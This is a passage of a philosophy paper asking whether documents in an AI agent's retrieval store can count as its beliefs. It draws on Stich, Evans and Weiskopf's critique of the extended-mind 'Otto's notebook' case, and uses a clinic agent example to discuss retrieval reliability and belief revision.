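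Explicitness probably does not make so much difference. Wright's scheming rat could not put anything into words, but its behaviour would give us a reason to credit it with beliefs. Gurpreet Rattan, replying to Knowles, pointed to unconscious prejudice. A man might unconsciously believe that women are oversensitive, and this could lead him to suspect consciously that a particular woman's complaints are exaggerated. His prejudice is unconscious but not isolated. So if the axioms of a theory of meaning are completely isolated, this cannot be only because they are unconscious.

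Weiss adds that some knowledge has limited use because of its subject. Knowing how to force checkmate with two bishops helps you only at chess. This is true, but it is no more of a problem for Evans than *Bleak House* was, because the knowledge can still serve different goals within chess. A player who could not describe the method might use it to beat a rival but hold back from using it against a child.

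Waights Hickman, by contrast, accepts Evans's condition and argues that a speaker's knowledge of meaning satisfies it. In one example, David wants to arrange with Natalia to buy a present for their friend Jane, who is sitting at the same table with Anne. Only David and Natalia speak Spanish. A conversation in Spanish would be rude and look suspicious, so David speaks English but says that they should look for a "regalo", the Spanish word for a gift. His knowledge of the word leads to this choice only because he also believes that Natalia will understand it and the others won't, and wants to keep the secret without giving offence.

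This answers Wright's question for the word "regalo", since David would have used it differently or not at all if his desires had been different. But David could tell you what the word means, so his knowledge is explicit, and Wright had already granted that explicit knowledge of an axiom can serve many ends. The example would count against Evans only if knowledge that speakers cannot state could also serve many ends.

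Waights Hickman considers sentences such as "Young boys and girls like cats", which may or may not mean that the girls are young. Speakers notice the ambiguity and can deliberately pause or change their stress to prevent a misunderstanding, even though they could not state the principles that give the sentence its two meanings. She concludes that their sensitivity to meaning goes deeper than beliefs about whole sentences.

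A defender of Evans could reply that the speaker may need to believe only that the sentence has two meanings and that a pause would favour one of them. These are beliefs about a whole sentence and how to say it, which Evans and Wright can accept. The principles that produce the two meanings might still serve only one purpose. Waights Hickman's example shows that speakers use the results of their linguistic knowledge flexibly, but it leaves open whether they can use the principles themselves as flexibly.

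She concedes that knowledge of meaning is useful only for producing and understanding language, and that speakers cannot use their implicit knowledge of a rule to correct a linguist's theory. That is why the speakers in Stich's example don't conclude that Chomsky is mistaken. In her view, they would have to recognise that the rule holds in their language, and they can have the rule without recognising this. She compares them to a patient whose analyst suggests that they have an unconscious prejudice. The patient accepts that the analyst is right if the prejudice exists, and it does exist, but the patient won't conclude that the analyst is right while the prejudice remains unconscious.

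This is a reasonable account of why the inference fails, but the rule is still just as isolated. Someone who believes that the museum is on 53rd Street can effortlessly infer "it is true that the museum is on 53rd Street." If a speaker cannot make the same inference with a rule of grammar, the rule lacks a connection that beliefs normally have.

Waights Hickman's remarks about explicit beliefs are more persuasive. A student may never be able to see how two mathematical propositions she believes bear on each other, however much help she gets, but it would be absurd to conclude that she doesn't believe them. Her teacher's ability to connect them is irrelevant, because integration depends on how the beliefs can combine in her own thinking. This supports Marley-Payne's view that requiring complete integration is too demanding. Waights Hickman has also shown that a state confined to one activity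 can still respond to many different desires. This answers Wright's question about the meanings of words, but his question about the principles that combine words remains open.

### The requirement in three clauses

Stich's and Evans's conditions can be put together as a single requirement. On this view, a state that carries the information that $p$ is a belief only if it meets all of these clauses:

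1. Premise use. The subject can use the state as a premise together with almost any of their other beliefs, and so arrive at new beliefs.
2. Revisability by other beliefs. The subject's other beliefs can lead them, by inference, to acquire the state, change it or give it up.
3. Service to many goals. The state can contribute to different actions as the subject's goals change, and what it contributes depends on the subject's other beliefs.

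The clause on revisability extends Stich's point that inference can lead to a belief as well as from it. A person who hears that a laboratory found no cyanide in the soup can stop believing it is poisoned without having to taste it. The rat would presumably have to eat the food again and stay well.

All three clauses use the word "can", so a person may overlook a belief when they need it and still have it. Evans, like Stich, set no minimum, so some states will be borderline. The clauses do not require the subject to be conscious of the state or able to put it into words, and they allow the state to be about a narrow topic. For example, a record about the refrigeration in one building could meet all three if the agent that kept it could reason from it, correct it and act on it for different purposes.

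## Whether an unretrieved document fails the requirement

The clinic's agent sent a nurse to Dock Street while its store held D2, the document about the refrigeration there. D2 mattered to the errand but played no part in the agent's reasoning. This suggests a short argument that the agent did not believe it:

1. A belief must be able to interact with the subject's other beliefs.
2. A document that an agent has not retrieved cannot interact with the agent's other beliefs.
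3. So a document that an agent has not retrieved is not one of its beliefs.

The first premise summarizes the requirement drawn from Stich and Evans, and the second seems to follow from how retrieval works. No published work appears to apply their conditions to document stores. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025) comes closest. It uses Davies's account of tacit knowledge to explain the behaviour of language models, and it mentions Evans's point that people can use beliefs in a wider range of contexts. But it is about structure inside the model, not texts that an agent can search.

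Some philosophers would reject this conclusion. In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) discuss agents in a simulated town called Smallville. Each agent keeps a long record, in plain English, of what it observes and plans. Most of this record is outside the context window at any moment, but they hold that the best candidate for an agent's belief that $p$ is a sentence in the record stating that $p$.

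The argument works only if "able to interact" means the same thing in both premises, and it can mean at least four things.

### Four readings of "able to interact"

| Reading | What it requires of a belief | A mother's maiden name, while out of mind | D2, before retrieval | A sentence in a library book |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current interaction | It is interacting with other beliefs now | Fails | Fails | Fails |
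| Direct interaction | It could interact without anything first copying it elsewhere | Depends on how memory works | Fails | Fails |
| Possible retrieval | It could interact after some possible search | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Reliable retrieval | The subject would retrieve it in most tasks to which it is relevant | Passes | Probably fails | Usually fails |

If a belief must be interacting with other beliefs now, the second premise is true, because under Du's equation an unretrieved document makes no difference to the agent's next action as long as the search returns the same results. But the first premise then rules out every standing belief, so Inga would have no belief about the museum while she slept. Stich and Evans can't have meant this, since both asked what a belief could contribute to, whether or not it is in use.

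Palermos accepts the consequence and defends what he calls epistemic presentism, on which people have no standing beliefs and can believe things only in the present. One of his reasons is "cognitive bloat": if a state is a belief whenever it plays the right role, people may believe everything in the books they can consult. Presentism avoids this, but it makes the argument about documents uninteresting, because D2 fails for the same reason that everything the nurse isn't thinking about fails.

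One can distinguish stored from active information without going so far. *Operative Contexts*, a paper on memory in AI agents, separates what an agent has stored from its "operative context", the information that guides its behaviour. D2 was outside the operative context when the agent answered the nurse, whether or not the agent believed it.

The direct interaction reading allows dormant beliefs but requires that they be able to interact from where they are stored. D2 clearly fails this requirement because it cannot combine with the refrigeration rule until the software copies it into the context window.

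It is hard to see why copying should matter so much. Before a language model can run, its weights must be copied from disk into the processors' memory, and portions of them are copied again during each computation. This seems no reason to deny that the model's general knowledge could be belief. Human memories may need some kind of retrieval too.

An agent's store could be so small that the software copies all of it into the context window before every answer. Every document in it would then fail the requirement on the direct interaction reading, yet none would ever be missing from the agent's reasoning. Stich and Evans ask what a state can lead to, and neither says where it must be or how its content must get into reasoning. D2's disadvantage is that a search has to select it, and the search ranks documents by their similarity to the nurse's question.

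Suppose, then, that a belief only has to be able to interact after some possible retrieval. The first premise is now easy to accept, but the second is false. A question about the fridges at Dock Street would probably have retrieved D2. In a system that converts queries and documents into vectors in the same way, a query that repeated D2 word for word would have a similarity of 1 to D2, so no other document could outrank D2.

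Retrieval is less certain for combinations of documents. *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* (2025) proves that, for vectors with any fixed number of dimensions, there are collections in which no query returns certain sets of documents as the top $k$ results. For example, suppose each vector has two dimensions, so that it points in a compass direction, and the search returns the two documents closest in direction to the query. If four documents point north, north-east, east and south-west, no query returns north and east together. A query closer to both of them than to north-east has to point roughly south-west, and then the south-west document comes first.

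Real embedding models use much longer vectors, and the proof covers only models that give each document a single vector. An agent that can search twice might find the two documents separately. But an agent that searches only once may be unable to retrieve some pairs of documents together, however the user words the question.

The main problem with the possible retrieval reading is that nearly every book meets the requirement. A sentence in a library book can bear on anything you believe once you have read it, and you could find it with a catalogue and enough time. The requirement is only a necessary condition for belief, so a book can meet it without being a belief. But a requirement this easy to meet does little to separate beliefs from other information.

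It would not even exclude the state in Hess's men that records pupil size, since asking them about the pupils could lead them to form a belief they can reason from.

The remaining reading is reliable retrieval, which requires the agent to be disposed to retrieve a document in most of the tasks to which it is relevant. Library books usually fail this test, since most people seldom turn to the right page when it is relevant. A mother's maiden name passes if it comes to mind when the bank asks for it. The first premise is more plausible on this reading, but it needs a limit on relevance, because almost any fact can bear on almost any other and nobody recalls a belief every time it might help. A fair test covers only tasks in which the subject would see the connection if they had both pieces of information in mind.

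The second premise is now that agents do not reliably retrieve their documents, which is true of some documents and false of others. The agent would retrieve D1 whenever anyone asked where the vaccines were, and answering that question is D1's main use. It would retrieve D2 for questions about fridges but seldom for deliveries and collections, where D2 matters most. D1 could therefore be a belief while it is in the store, even if D2 is not a belief. On this reading, it makes no difference that neither document is in the context window at the moment.

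Real agents store information that they cannot reliably retrieve. *MemAudit* (2026) compared everything in agents' stores with what their normal searches returned, and found that relevant evidence was often in the store but missing from the top results. *SAGE* (2026) analyzed 39 examples that required combining memories, and an automated check classed 38 of them as failures to retrieve the needed memories in the top ten results.

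One question in the *SAGE* analysis was about the role of community support in a man's career. Three stored memories described how local ties and a partnership had brought him guests and referrals. None ranked in the top ten, and the model gave a plausible general answer. Like the nurse, a user would have had no sign that anything was missing.

Such failures make it hard to accept that a stored sentence is enough for belief. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini say that the sentence comes with the right dispositions. They quote Robert Stalnaker's definition, on which to believe $p$ is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy your desires if $p$ and your other beliefs were true. The clinic's agent aims to supply usable vaccines. If D2 is true, sending the nurse to Dock Street does not serve that aim, so storing D2 has not given the agent the disposition it needs for this errand.

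The Smallville agents' language model scores memories for importance as well as judging their relevance, so an important fact is more likely to be retrieved. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini may therefore be right that these agents believe many of the sentences in their records, but that would be partly because the agents retrieve them.

There is no exact point at which retrieval becomes reliable enough. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) quotes a passage in which Clark and Chalmers allow that in intermediate cases it may be indeterminate whether someone has a belief, or that the answer may depend on the standards in use.

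Another response is to reject the first premise. Smithies would do so because he counts an accessible but isolated state as a belief. Hurley, in *Making sense of animals*, argues that an animal can have reasons for action that are tied to a particular context, without the inferential promiscuity that Stich describes. By analogy, D2 might give the agent a reason to call a repairer when someone asks about the fridges, even though D2 never affects an order. But Hurley's claim is about reasons for action, so Stich could accept it and still deny that the states behind such reasons are beliefs.

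### How a document differs from a rule of grammar

An unretrieved document is isolated in a different way from the stored rule in Stich's Chomsky example. The two can look alike because in both cases the system fails to draw an obvious conclusion from information it contains.

The rule of grammar is active whenever you listen to someone speak your language, but it affects only how you understand and judge sentences. D2 does much less while it is in the store, where it cannot combine with other documents the way the rule combines with other rules to produce an interpretation. But the search can retrieve D2, and the agent can then use it in reasoning about any subject.

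Suppose D2 is in the context window. If the nurse wants vaccines, the agent can warn her not to use any from Dock Street. If the manager wants to save money, it can suggest giving up the building. If a supplier needs a delivery address, the agent can rule out Dock Street for insulin but still offer it for bandages, because it knows bandages don't need to be cold. D2 would then serve many projects, and its influence on each would depend on the agent's other commitments, as Evans required.

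Revising a document also requires finding it first. News that the refrigeration is working again cannot change D2 unless the agent or its software finds D2 and rewrites it.

The rule can therefore affect only certain things, while the document can't affect anything until it is retrieved. This makes "subdoxastic" a poor description of D2. Stich's subdoxastic states belong to special-purpose systems, whereas the store can hold documents on any subject and pass them to the same general reasoning. If the argument about D2 succeeds, D2 is not a belief, but it would be more like an unread letter than a measurement of binocular disparity.

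### Fodor's notion of encapsulation

An unretrieved document may seem "encapsulated", a term from Jerry Fodor's *The Modularity of Mind* (1983). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009), a processing system is encapsulated to the extent that it cannot consult information stored elsewhere while it works on its inputs. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, for example, two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, even after you have measured them. This suggests that your visual system cannot use the measurement.

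The word "encapsulation" fits a document only loosely. Encapsulation is a property of systems that process information, which a document does not do. It also limits what information can get into a system, whereas D2's information is already in the store and has not come out. Fodor called limits on what comes out "limited central accessibility", a term that covers the intermediate results that a system computes but a person cannot report. Even this is too strong for D2, because an ordinary question about the fridges would retrieve it.

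The search is a better candidate for encapsulation, because it cannot consult the refrigeration rule unless the language model has already used the rule in writing the query. The agent as a whole is less encapsulated. The philosopher Peter Carruthers distinguishes systems that can use no outside information from systems that can use some of it but not all. Richard Samuels points out that a system can have unlimited access to a database without reading everything in it. Similarly, the agent can retrieve any document but leaves most of them unread. The difficulty with D2 is that the search is unlikely to select it, and calling it encapsulated would wrongly suggest a barrier around it.

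Fodor denied that belief formation is encapsulated because he thought ordinary belief formation works much like science, where anything a scientist knows could in principle matter to what the scientist should believe about anything else. In his words, "our botany constrains our astronomy". A maintenance record, for example, can bear on whether a vaccine is safe to use. An agent that searches for information only by its similarity to the question will tend to miss such connections.

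### Conclusions that need two documents

Inferences often need more than one document. To conclude that the vaccines may be spoiled, the agent needs D1, D2 and the refrigeration rule. The rule is always in the context window. Suppose that the clinic changes the agent so that it copies several documents at a time. Across the different ways in which staff might word the question, it now retrieves D1 with probability 0.9 and D2 with probability 0.4. If the two retrievals are independent, the probability of both is

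$$0.9 \times 0.4 = 0.36$$

| What the search returns | Probability | What the agent can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| D1 and D2 | 0.36 | The vaccines may be spoiled |
| D1 without D2 | 0.54 | The vaccines are at Dock Street |
| D2 without D1 | 0.04 | Dock Street has no refrigeration |
| Neither | 0.06 | Nothing about Dock Street |

In more than half of cases, the agent would send someone to Dock Street without a warning.

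Testing documents one at a time can therefore make an agent's store look better integrated than it is. Two documents that the agent retrieved in 60% of the relevant tasks would each pass the reliable retrieval reading, but if the retrievals were independent, the agent would retrieve both only 36% of the time. The problem grows with the number of premises. If an inference needed seven documents, each with an independent 90% chance of retrieval, the agent would retrieve all seven less than half the time ($0.9^7 \approx 0.48$).

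Retrievals are rarely independent in practice. If the individual probabilities stay at 0.9 and 0.4, the chance of getting both documents is between 0.3 and 0.4, however the retrievals are related. A better search method can also change these probabilities. For example, an agent that reads D1 and then searches for "Dock Street" is much more likely to find D2.

*MemMachine* (2026) tested an agent that could run a chain of queries in which later queries built on earlier results. On questions where one fact leads to another, this method retrieved 95.31% of the facts needed. Across the full set of 500 questions the gain was modest, from 90.98% with the system's ordinary search to 92.31%. *Beyond Retrieval Failure* (2026) found that an agent retrieved more of the available evidence when it kept track of what it still needed, even with the same search tool.

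Even when the agent retrieves both documents, the model still has to connect them. *CreaMem* (2026), which describes a memory system for personal agents, gives an example of failure at each step. One question was about a man's second gaming tournament. The system had stored the event and the name of the game, *Street Fighter*, in separate entries, and it retrieved only the event. For a question about an endorsement deal, the system retrieved both an unnamed deal for outdoor gear and the man's earlier interest in the brand Under Armour, but the model did not connect them. The second failure is a failure of reasoning, so it is no grounds for denying that the entries are beliefs. The agent in the clinic's case might also retrieve D1 and D2 and still miss the danger, so 36% is the most one could expect there.

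We can't tell from the 36% figure whether D2 is a belief, because neither Stich nor Evans set a minimum. Comparing tasks would be more informative. If the search returned D2 40% of the time for a vaccine collection and 40% of the time for a bandage collection, D2's importance to the errand would not be affecting how often it was retrieved. If the figure for bandages were only 5%, retrieval would depend, at least roughly, on what D2 implies.

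### Whether retrieval revives a belief or forms a new one

D2 contributes to the agent's reasoning only after retrieval, so whether it is a belief before then depends partly on whether retrieval revives a belief or forms a new one. Asking someone for their mother's maiden name revives a belief, while asking one of Hess's men about the pupils leads him to form one. If retrieval is like the maiden-name case, D2 was a standing belief all along, and the inferences that follow show what it could already do. If retrieval is like the pupil case, D2 is evidence, and the inferences come from a belief the agent has just formed.

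Stich distinguishes his two cases by which inferences the stored information could support beforehand. Which inferences D2 could support beforehand is in dispute, so deciding its case requires other evidence.

Whether retrieval revives an earlier belief may depend on the document's history. If the building manager typed D2 into the store and the agent has never read it, there seems to be no earlier belief to revive. The agent could form the belief when it first reads D2 and revive it later. D1 might be different, because the agent might have worked out the location from a delivery note and written D1 itself, as the Smallville agents do when they summarise what they observe.

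Training changes how the model responds to many inputs from then on, whereas uploading D2 changes nothing the agent does until a search returns it. This difference counts against the reply that uploading a document gives an agent a belief, as training does.

Another test is whether the agent endorses a retrieved text without weighing its source. People usually rely on their own beliefs without first asking where they came from, but they do ask this about a letter from a stranger. An experimenter could prepare two versions of D1, one signed by the clinic's manager and one unsigned, and deliver each either from the store or in a user's message. Three results would be especially informative:

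- The agent trusts the signed version more in a message, but accepts both versions equally from the store. This would suggest revival, because the agent treats stored text as already settled.
- It trusts the signed version more in both places. This would suggest that it treats its documents as evidence.
- It accepts everything equally. This would show only that it is gullible. Someone who believes every newspaper they read did not already believe today's before opening it.

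A programmer can also make the agent accept its stored records automatically. Khan and Lipizzi argue that automatic endorsement depends on how the agent uses its store, not just on the store. In one of their designs, ordinary code checks the store before every action for a record that the agent has already done the same thing, and the agent acts on the result. This guarantees that the agent uses the record, but does not require the model to assess whether the record is true.

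Endorsement might even be what turns a memory into a belief. In a comment included in *The Inga-Otto Thought Experiment*, a blog discussion of Clark and Chalmers, the philosopher Daniel Weiskopf discusses a character called Dotto, who retrieves a name to match a face. Weiskopf suggests that Dotto remembers the name but does not yet believe it is the person's name, because he must also endorse what he has retrieved. If this is right, an agent could retrieve a memory and still have to form the belief.

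A further test is whether the agent treats the text as its own earlier view or as a report. Suppose D1 is in the context window and the nurse says the vaccines have always been at Hill Road. An agent that treated D1 as its own view would conclude that it had been mistaken, while one that treated D1 as a report would conclude that the record was wrong.

The agent's choice of words is weak evidence for either, because its instructions may tell it to write "I remember" about everything it retrieves. An agent can also make false statements about its memories. *My system denied having memories* describes a conversation in which the writer repeated something they had told a system with external memory days before. The system replied that it had no memory of previous conversations, although the writer's earlier sentence was in its input. Twenty hours later, it brought up the retrieved memories without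 being asked. This is a single anecdote, but a test that relied on the system's own description would have given opposite results within a day.

The agent's response to a correction would be better evidence. People who discover they were wrong about something have reason to reconsider what they concluded from it. If the agent rechecked the orders it had sent to Dock Street, it would be treating D1 as something it had accepted. But a careful reader who had relied on someone else's report would do the same. Rechecking would therefore show that the agent had accepted D1 by the time it placed those orders, and would give no reason to think it believed D2, which it had never read.

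## Weiskopf's argument that external records are not beliefs

The clinic's agent retrieves D1 whenever someone asks where the vaccines are, so D1 doesn't have D2's retrieval problem. But suppose the nurse corrects the agent, and it accepts that the vaccines are at Hill Road. Unless the agent or its software also rewrites D1, the store will still contain the sentence "All vaccine stock is kept at Dock Street." A person who accepted the correction, however, would stop believing that the stock was at Dock Street. Weiskopf (2008), in *Patrolling the mind's boundaries*, used this difference to argue against the best-known case for beliefs outside the head.

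### Otto's notebook

Clark and Chalmers compare Inga, who remembers where the museum is, with Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease. Otto carries a notebook everywhere, writes down what he learns and looks it up when he needs it. When he hears about an exhibition at the museum, he reads in his notebook that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. They hold that Otto believed this before he looked it up, just as Inga believed it before she recalled it. They also imagine a twin who is identical to Otto from the skin inwards but once wrote "51st Street" by mistake. The twin walks to 51st Street, so the two men apparently differ in belief because their notebooks differ.

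The argument rests on functionalism, the view that a state's role makes it the kind of mental state it is. If Otto's entry plays the role of a belief, it shouldn't matter that the entry is on paper. An opponent has to find some important difference between Otto and Inga, and can't just point out that her information is in her head, since whether that matters is the point in dispute.

Four features of Otto's case, according to Clark and Chalmers, make it natural to speak of belief:

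1. When information in the notebook would be relevant, Otto rarely acts without consulting it.
2. The information is directly available to him without difficulty.
3. He automatically endorses what he finds there.
4. He consciously endorsed the information at some point in the past, and it is in the notebook because he did.

Clark and Chalmers have doubts about the fourth feature, because people may acquire some beliefs through subliminal perception. In the discussion on *The Inga-Otto Thought Experiment*, Chalmers says the features are close to sufficient for belief but certainly not necessary. Weiskopf says in the same discussion that he had taken them to be proposed as roughly sufficient, and had argued that they are not sufficient.

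The most common objection to the example is that, before he reads the entry, Otto may believe only that the address is in his notebook, and that he forms a belief about the museum once he has looked. Clark, in *Memento's Revenge*, answers that one could equally say that Inga believes only that the address is in her memory. He argues that this would needlessly complicate the explanation, and that Otto uses his notebook as automatically as Inga uses her memory.

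Wikforss (2014) argues in *Extended Belief and Extended Knowledge* that the comparison between Inga and Otto fails. When Inga recalls the address, a belief she already has becomes occurrent. If all she had believed beforehand was that her memory held the address, she would have had no standing belief about the museum at all. Otto can get from the notebook entry to the museum's address only with the help of further beliefs, such as that the notebook contains the address and that its entries are true. This is a reasonable point about Otto, but it assumes that a belief must interact directly with other beliefs, which gives a great deal of weight to how information travels. Weiskopf's objection would stand even if Otto could read his notebook by thought alone.

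### Beliefs that change together

Weiskopf grants that Otto's notebook has all four features. He thinks they leave out something that beliefs do, and his argument runs as follows.

1. A state is a belief only if it plays the role of a belief.
2. Part of that role is informational integration. When a person learns something, their related beliefs ordinarily change to fit.
3. Entries in a notebook do not ordinarily change when their owner learns something.
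4. So entries in a notebook do not play the role of beliefs, and they are not beliefs.

The first premise is the functionalism that Clark and Chalmers already accept. Weiskopf supports the second with everyday examples. If you believe that Sam and Max are married, you will normally believe that they live at the same address. If you then hear that they have divorced, you will probably stop believing that one or both of them live there, depending on who keeps the apartment. He does not specify exactly which beliefs are related or which changes are appropriate, because that would take a detailed theory of human reasoning.

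Weiskopf gives two cases for the third premise. Waldo has a milder memory problem than Otto and keeps some information in his head and some in a notebook. He writes down that the museum is on 53rd Street. Later he learns that the city has torn the museum down to build a bypass, and he remembers this but doesn't write it down. If Waldo also remembered that the museum café makes a good latte, he would now drop that belief or change it to the past tense. A sentence in his notebook about the latte would stay the same, as does the sentence about 53rd Street.

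In the second case, both records are in Otto's notebook. Page 10 gives the museum's address, and recording the museum's demolition on page 20 does not change that entry.

The clinic's agent can be in Waldo's position or Otto's. It is in Waldo's if the manager mentions in a message that Dock Street has closed for good, because the news is then in the agent's context window while D1 remains unchanged in the store. It is in Otto's if someone adds D3 and nobody edits D1.

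One might object to the second premise that some people cling to their beliefs whatever they hear. Weiskopf replies that beliefs respond to information the person takes to be relevant, so a fanatic who thinks nothing could count against a doctrine still believes it. This limit is sensible, but it means that an entry's failure to change in light of new information counts against its being a belief only if its owner would see that the information is relevant. Waldo plainly would see this if he had both sentences in front of him.

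### Change during storage

Stich asked what a state can contribute to reasoning, while Weiskopf asks what happens to it when it is not in use. Weiskopf says explicitly that he is discussing standing beliefs, and he says that "even in storage" beliefs undergo processes that alter or remove them.

A record can do well on one of the two requirements and badly on the other. If Otto always found page 10 when he wanted it and could combine the address with anything else he believed, he might use it to plan a walk, direct a tourist or work out a taxi fare. The entry would then do well on Stich's and Evans's requirements, but it would remain as Otto wrote it long after the demolition. In a spreadsheet, by contrast, the software recalculates the total when someone changes a price, but the total can't serve as a premise for conclusions about anything else.

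Weiskopf also requires more than the revisability clause drawn from Stich and Evans, which requires only that the subject's other beliefs be able to change the state. Otto can cross out page 10, so his entry meets that clause. Weiskopf requires the change to happen in the normal course of events. An AI agent that had permission to edit its store but seldom did would be in the same position as Otto.

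### Unbelief or irrationality

If the entries are Otto's standing beliefs, he believes both that the museum is on 53rd Street and that it no longer exists. Weiskopf says that either the entries are not beliefs, or they are the beliefs of "a particularly irrational agent". Only a seriously inattentive person could see the two sentences side by side and miss the conflict, since finding it doesn't take a long proof.

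Weiskopf objects to the second option that, if minds extend into notebooks and laptops as often as his opponents suggest, this sort of irrationality must be extremely common. Waldo would be irrational in this way just by forgetting that he once wrote something down about the museum. Some philosophers think that a person who is irrational enough has no beliefs at all, which would rule out the second option immediately, but Weiskopf does not rely on this.

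The problem gets worse as records accumulate. Weiskopf observes that people rarely overlook a related note on a single page but easily overlook one in a whole notebook or on a laptop, so the most useful stores are also the most likely to make their owners incoherent. Although most pairs of documents are unrelated, the opportunities for conflict grow much faster than the store, because a collection of $n$ documents contains $n(n-1)/2$ pairs. The clinic's store would contain 44,850 pairs at 300 documents and 4,498,500 at 3,000.

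Wikforss discusses Katalin Farkas's example of Lotte, who downloads a 37-volume history that she trusts completely. Lotte misremembers the date of the battle of Hastings as 1096. If the contents of the volumes are among her beliefs, she also believes that it took place in 1066, and she probably contradicts herself on countless other points without having done anything foolish. Wikforss calls this irrationality "theory-imposed". When people do hold contradictory beliefs, we can usually explain it by distraction, repression or self-deception, but Lotte shows no sign of any of these.

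This seems right about Lotte, who has never read most of what she downloaded. It is less clear about Waldo, since people often forget what they wrote last month. Saying that he has lost track of one of his beliefs assumes that the entry is a belief. Someone who doubts that can say just as naturally that he has forgotten about an old note.

Weiskopf also rejects the second option because it makes talk of belief less useful. We attribute beliefs to people partly to predict how they will respond to news. If I tell you that I have moved to another state, you will stop expecting my old phone number to work, even though your address book still contains it. But if we are told only that Otto believes both that the museum is on 53rd Street and that it has been demolished, it is hard to predict where he will go or what he will infer. Wikforss adds that the two beliefs give him a reason to go to 53rd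 Street and an equally strong reason not to.

You can predict what Otto will do if you know which page of his notebook he is reading. If he opens it at page 10, you can expect him to set off for 53rd Street, and if he opens it at page 20, he will probably stay at home. The supposed belief on the other page adds nothing to the prediction. Likewise, an engineer who wanted to know where the clinic's agent would send the nurse would look at the search scores of D1 and D3, since a list of what the store contains would be little help. Some philosophers defend inconsistent beliefs by tying each to the situations in which it guides action, which would restore some of the lost predictive power. Without such an addition, Weiskopf's point is a good one.

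Auf der Straße reports in *Simply Extended Mind* that Otto's defenders accept that rationality matters when we attribute beliefs, but deny that Otto is typically inconsistent. How often he is inconsistent depends on how quickly his world changes and how well he maintains his notebook, and the original story gives little detail about either. One could add to the story that Otto has a system for continually indexing and updating his entries. Auf der Straße points out that this replaces the claim that extended minds are everywhere with the less controversial claim that they are possible.

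### What Weiskopf concedes

Weiskopf thinks that beliefs could extend outside the body but that few or none do. He makes three concessions that bear on software.

For Weiskopf, it doesn't matter how beliefs are updated, as long as the right changes come about. Everyday talk about belief doesn't specify an algorithm for revising beliefs, so different creatures could use different ones. So Weiskopf doesn't use Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa's earlier argument against extended cognition, which was that the causal processes in a brain differ from those in a brain working with pencil and paper.

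Weiskopf accepts that a diligent notebook-keeper's entries could also be integrated like other beliefs. Waldo might check every page whenever he wrote a new sentence, or regularly compare the notebook with what he remembers. He would be doing consciously and with effort what most people's minds do quickly and without their noticing. But Weiskopf thinks hardly anyone checks a notebook this carefully, and Otto, as Clark and Chalmers describe him, does not.

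Weiskopf also considers Wanda, who has an electronic memory device connected directly to her brain. It stores information in the same format as her biological memory, runs the same basic processes and stays continuously linked to the rest of what she remembers. The device is outside her body, but Weiskopf thinks its states would be far better candidates for belief than anything in Otto's notebook. Wikforss likewise allows that a future device might qualify, though it would have to be much more sophisticated than a notebook or a phone.

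Much of Weiskopf's case against ordinary notebooks is therefore a claim about people's habits. Going through a notebook is tedious, so few people do it. This has very little bearing on AI agents, because a programmer can have the software run a check every time it stores a document. Systems with write-time revision attempt something similar. If one of them reliably made the right changes, Weiskopf would not object to its documents on grounds of integration, even though an ordinary program made the changes and the model never read most of the documents.

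Weiskopf calls sensible and timely updating a major challenge for artificial intelligence, and connects it with the frame problem, the difficulty of working out which of a system's many stored items a given change affects. When someone stores D2, about the refrigeration at Dock Street, a document stating that Dock Street can accept insulin deliveries should also change. The two documents share little besides the street name, so a program could compare D2 with only the most similar entries in the store and never reach the one about insulin.

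### Three replies from Kyselo and Walter

Miriam Kyselo and Sven Walter defended Otto in *Belief Integration in Action* (2011). They take Weiskopf to hold that new beliefs usually become integrated with old ones rapidly, automatically and unconsciously, and they make three replies.

They first propose a different account of integration, which emphasises the role of action in thinking and the fact that thinkers have bodies and surroundings. On this account, Otto can integrate his information by using his notebook. Whether this answers Weiskopf depends on what Otto does with the notebook.

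He might walk to 53rd Street, find a bypass and correct page 10 when he gets home. But that correction would come from seeing the bypass, not from page 20, much as Evans's rat would have to eat the food again to lose its aversion. Weiskopf requires new information to change the old beliefs it bears on, and what is written on page 20 doesn't change what is written on page 10.

Otto might instead look up every entry about the museum before he sets out, notice that page 20 overrides page 10, and cross out the older entry. Clark and Chalmers allow for this when they mention that his information may be "slightly modified on occasion" when he uses it. If he did this routinely, he would be close to the diligent Waldo, and Weiskopf could hardly object.

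The difficult case is one in which Otto always reads both pages, acts on the later one and crosses nothing out. Page 10 never changes, so it doesn't fit Weiskopf's statement that beliefs change even in storage, but Otto would behave just as if the page had changed. Anyone who knew that he had recorded the demolition could predict that he would stay at home, which is the sort of prediction Weiskopf wants beliefs to support. Since Weiskopf says the means of updating is unimportant, it seems he ought to accept this method too. An agent that always retrieved D1 and D3 together and trusted the newer one would then be integrated on this point without ever editing its store. But its integration would again depend on retrieval, and a single search that returned only D1 would send the nurse to Dock Street.

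An experiment by Khan and Lipizzi shows how much can depend on whether an agent consults its records. They ran their automatic check for repeated actions with a fixed time limit on using memory. When the store ran inside the agent's own process and answered in about 100 microseconds, the agents took no redundant actions. With a delay of 110 milliseconds, even a single lookup exceeded the limit, and an average of 7.2 out of 12 actions were redundant.

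Weiskopf raises a similar case about desire. Normally, you stop wanting something once you believe you have it, but if the news that you have it is only in your notebook, you will probably go on wanting it. In the experiment, a record that a task was finished stopped the agent from repeating the task only when the agent had time to look at the record. Action can take the place of integration, as Kyselo and Walter suggest, without any change to the record, but only if the agent looks at it.

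Their second reply is that speed and automaticity are not essential to belief. Weiskopf had already written that integration is normally fast and unconscious but need not be either, and that people sometimes revise their beliefs slowly and with effort. Some of his wording does invite the criticism. He complains that Waldo's entries don't change "automatically and unconsciously", and when he discusses stubborn people he describes beliefs as typically open to "automatic, largely effortless revision". But Otto's entries fail because most of them never change at all, not because they change too slowly. A program that corrected the clinic's store every night would be slow by the standards of conversation, and the agent might still give out the wrong address in the afternoon before the correction, but Weiskopf's text gives no reason to exclude such a program.

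Kyselo and Walter's last and most ambitious reply is that even if rapid and automatic integration is part of the everyday idea of belief, external records are similar enough to beliefs for us to group them together for all practical and scientific purposes. Clark and Chalmers had already said that they were recommending a broader use of the word "belief" that they thought would explain more, not trying to settle how people use it. Showing that notebook entries lack part of belief's everyday role is therefore not enough to refute them.

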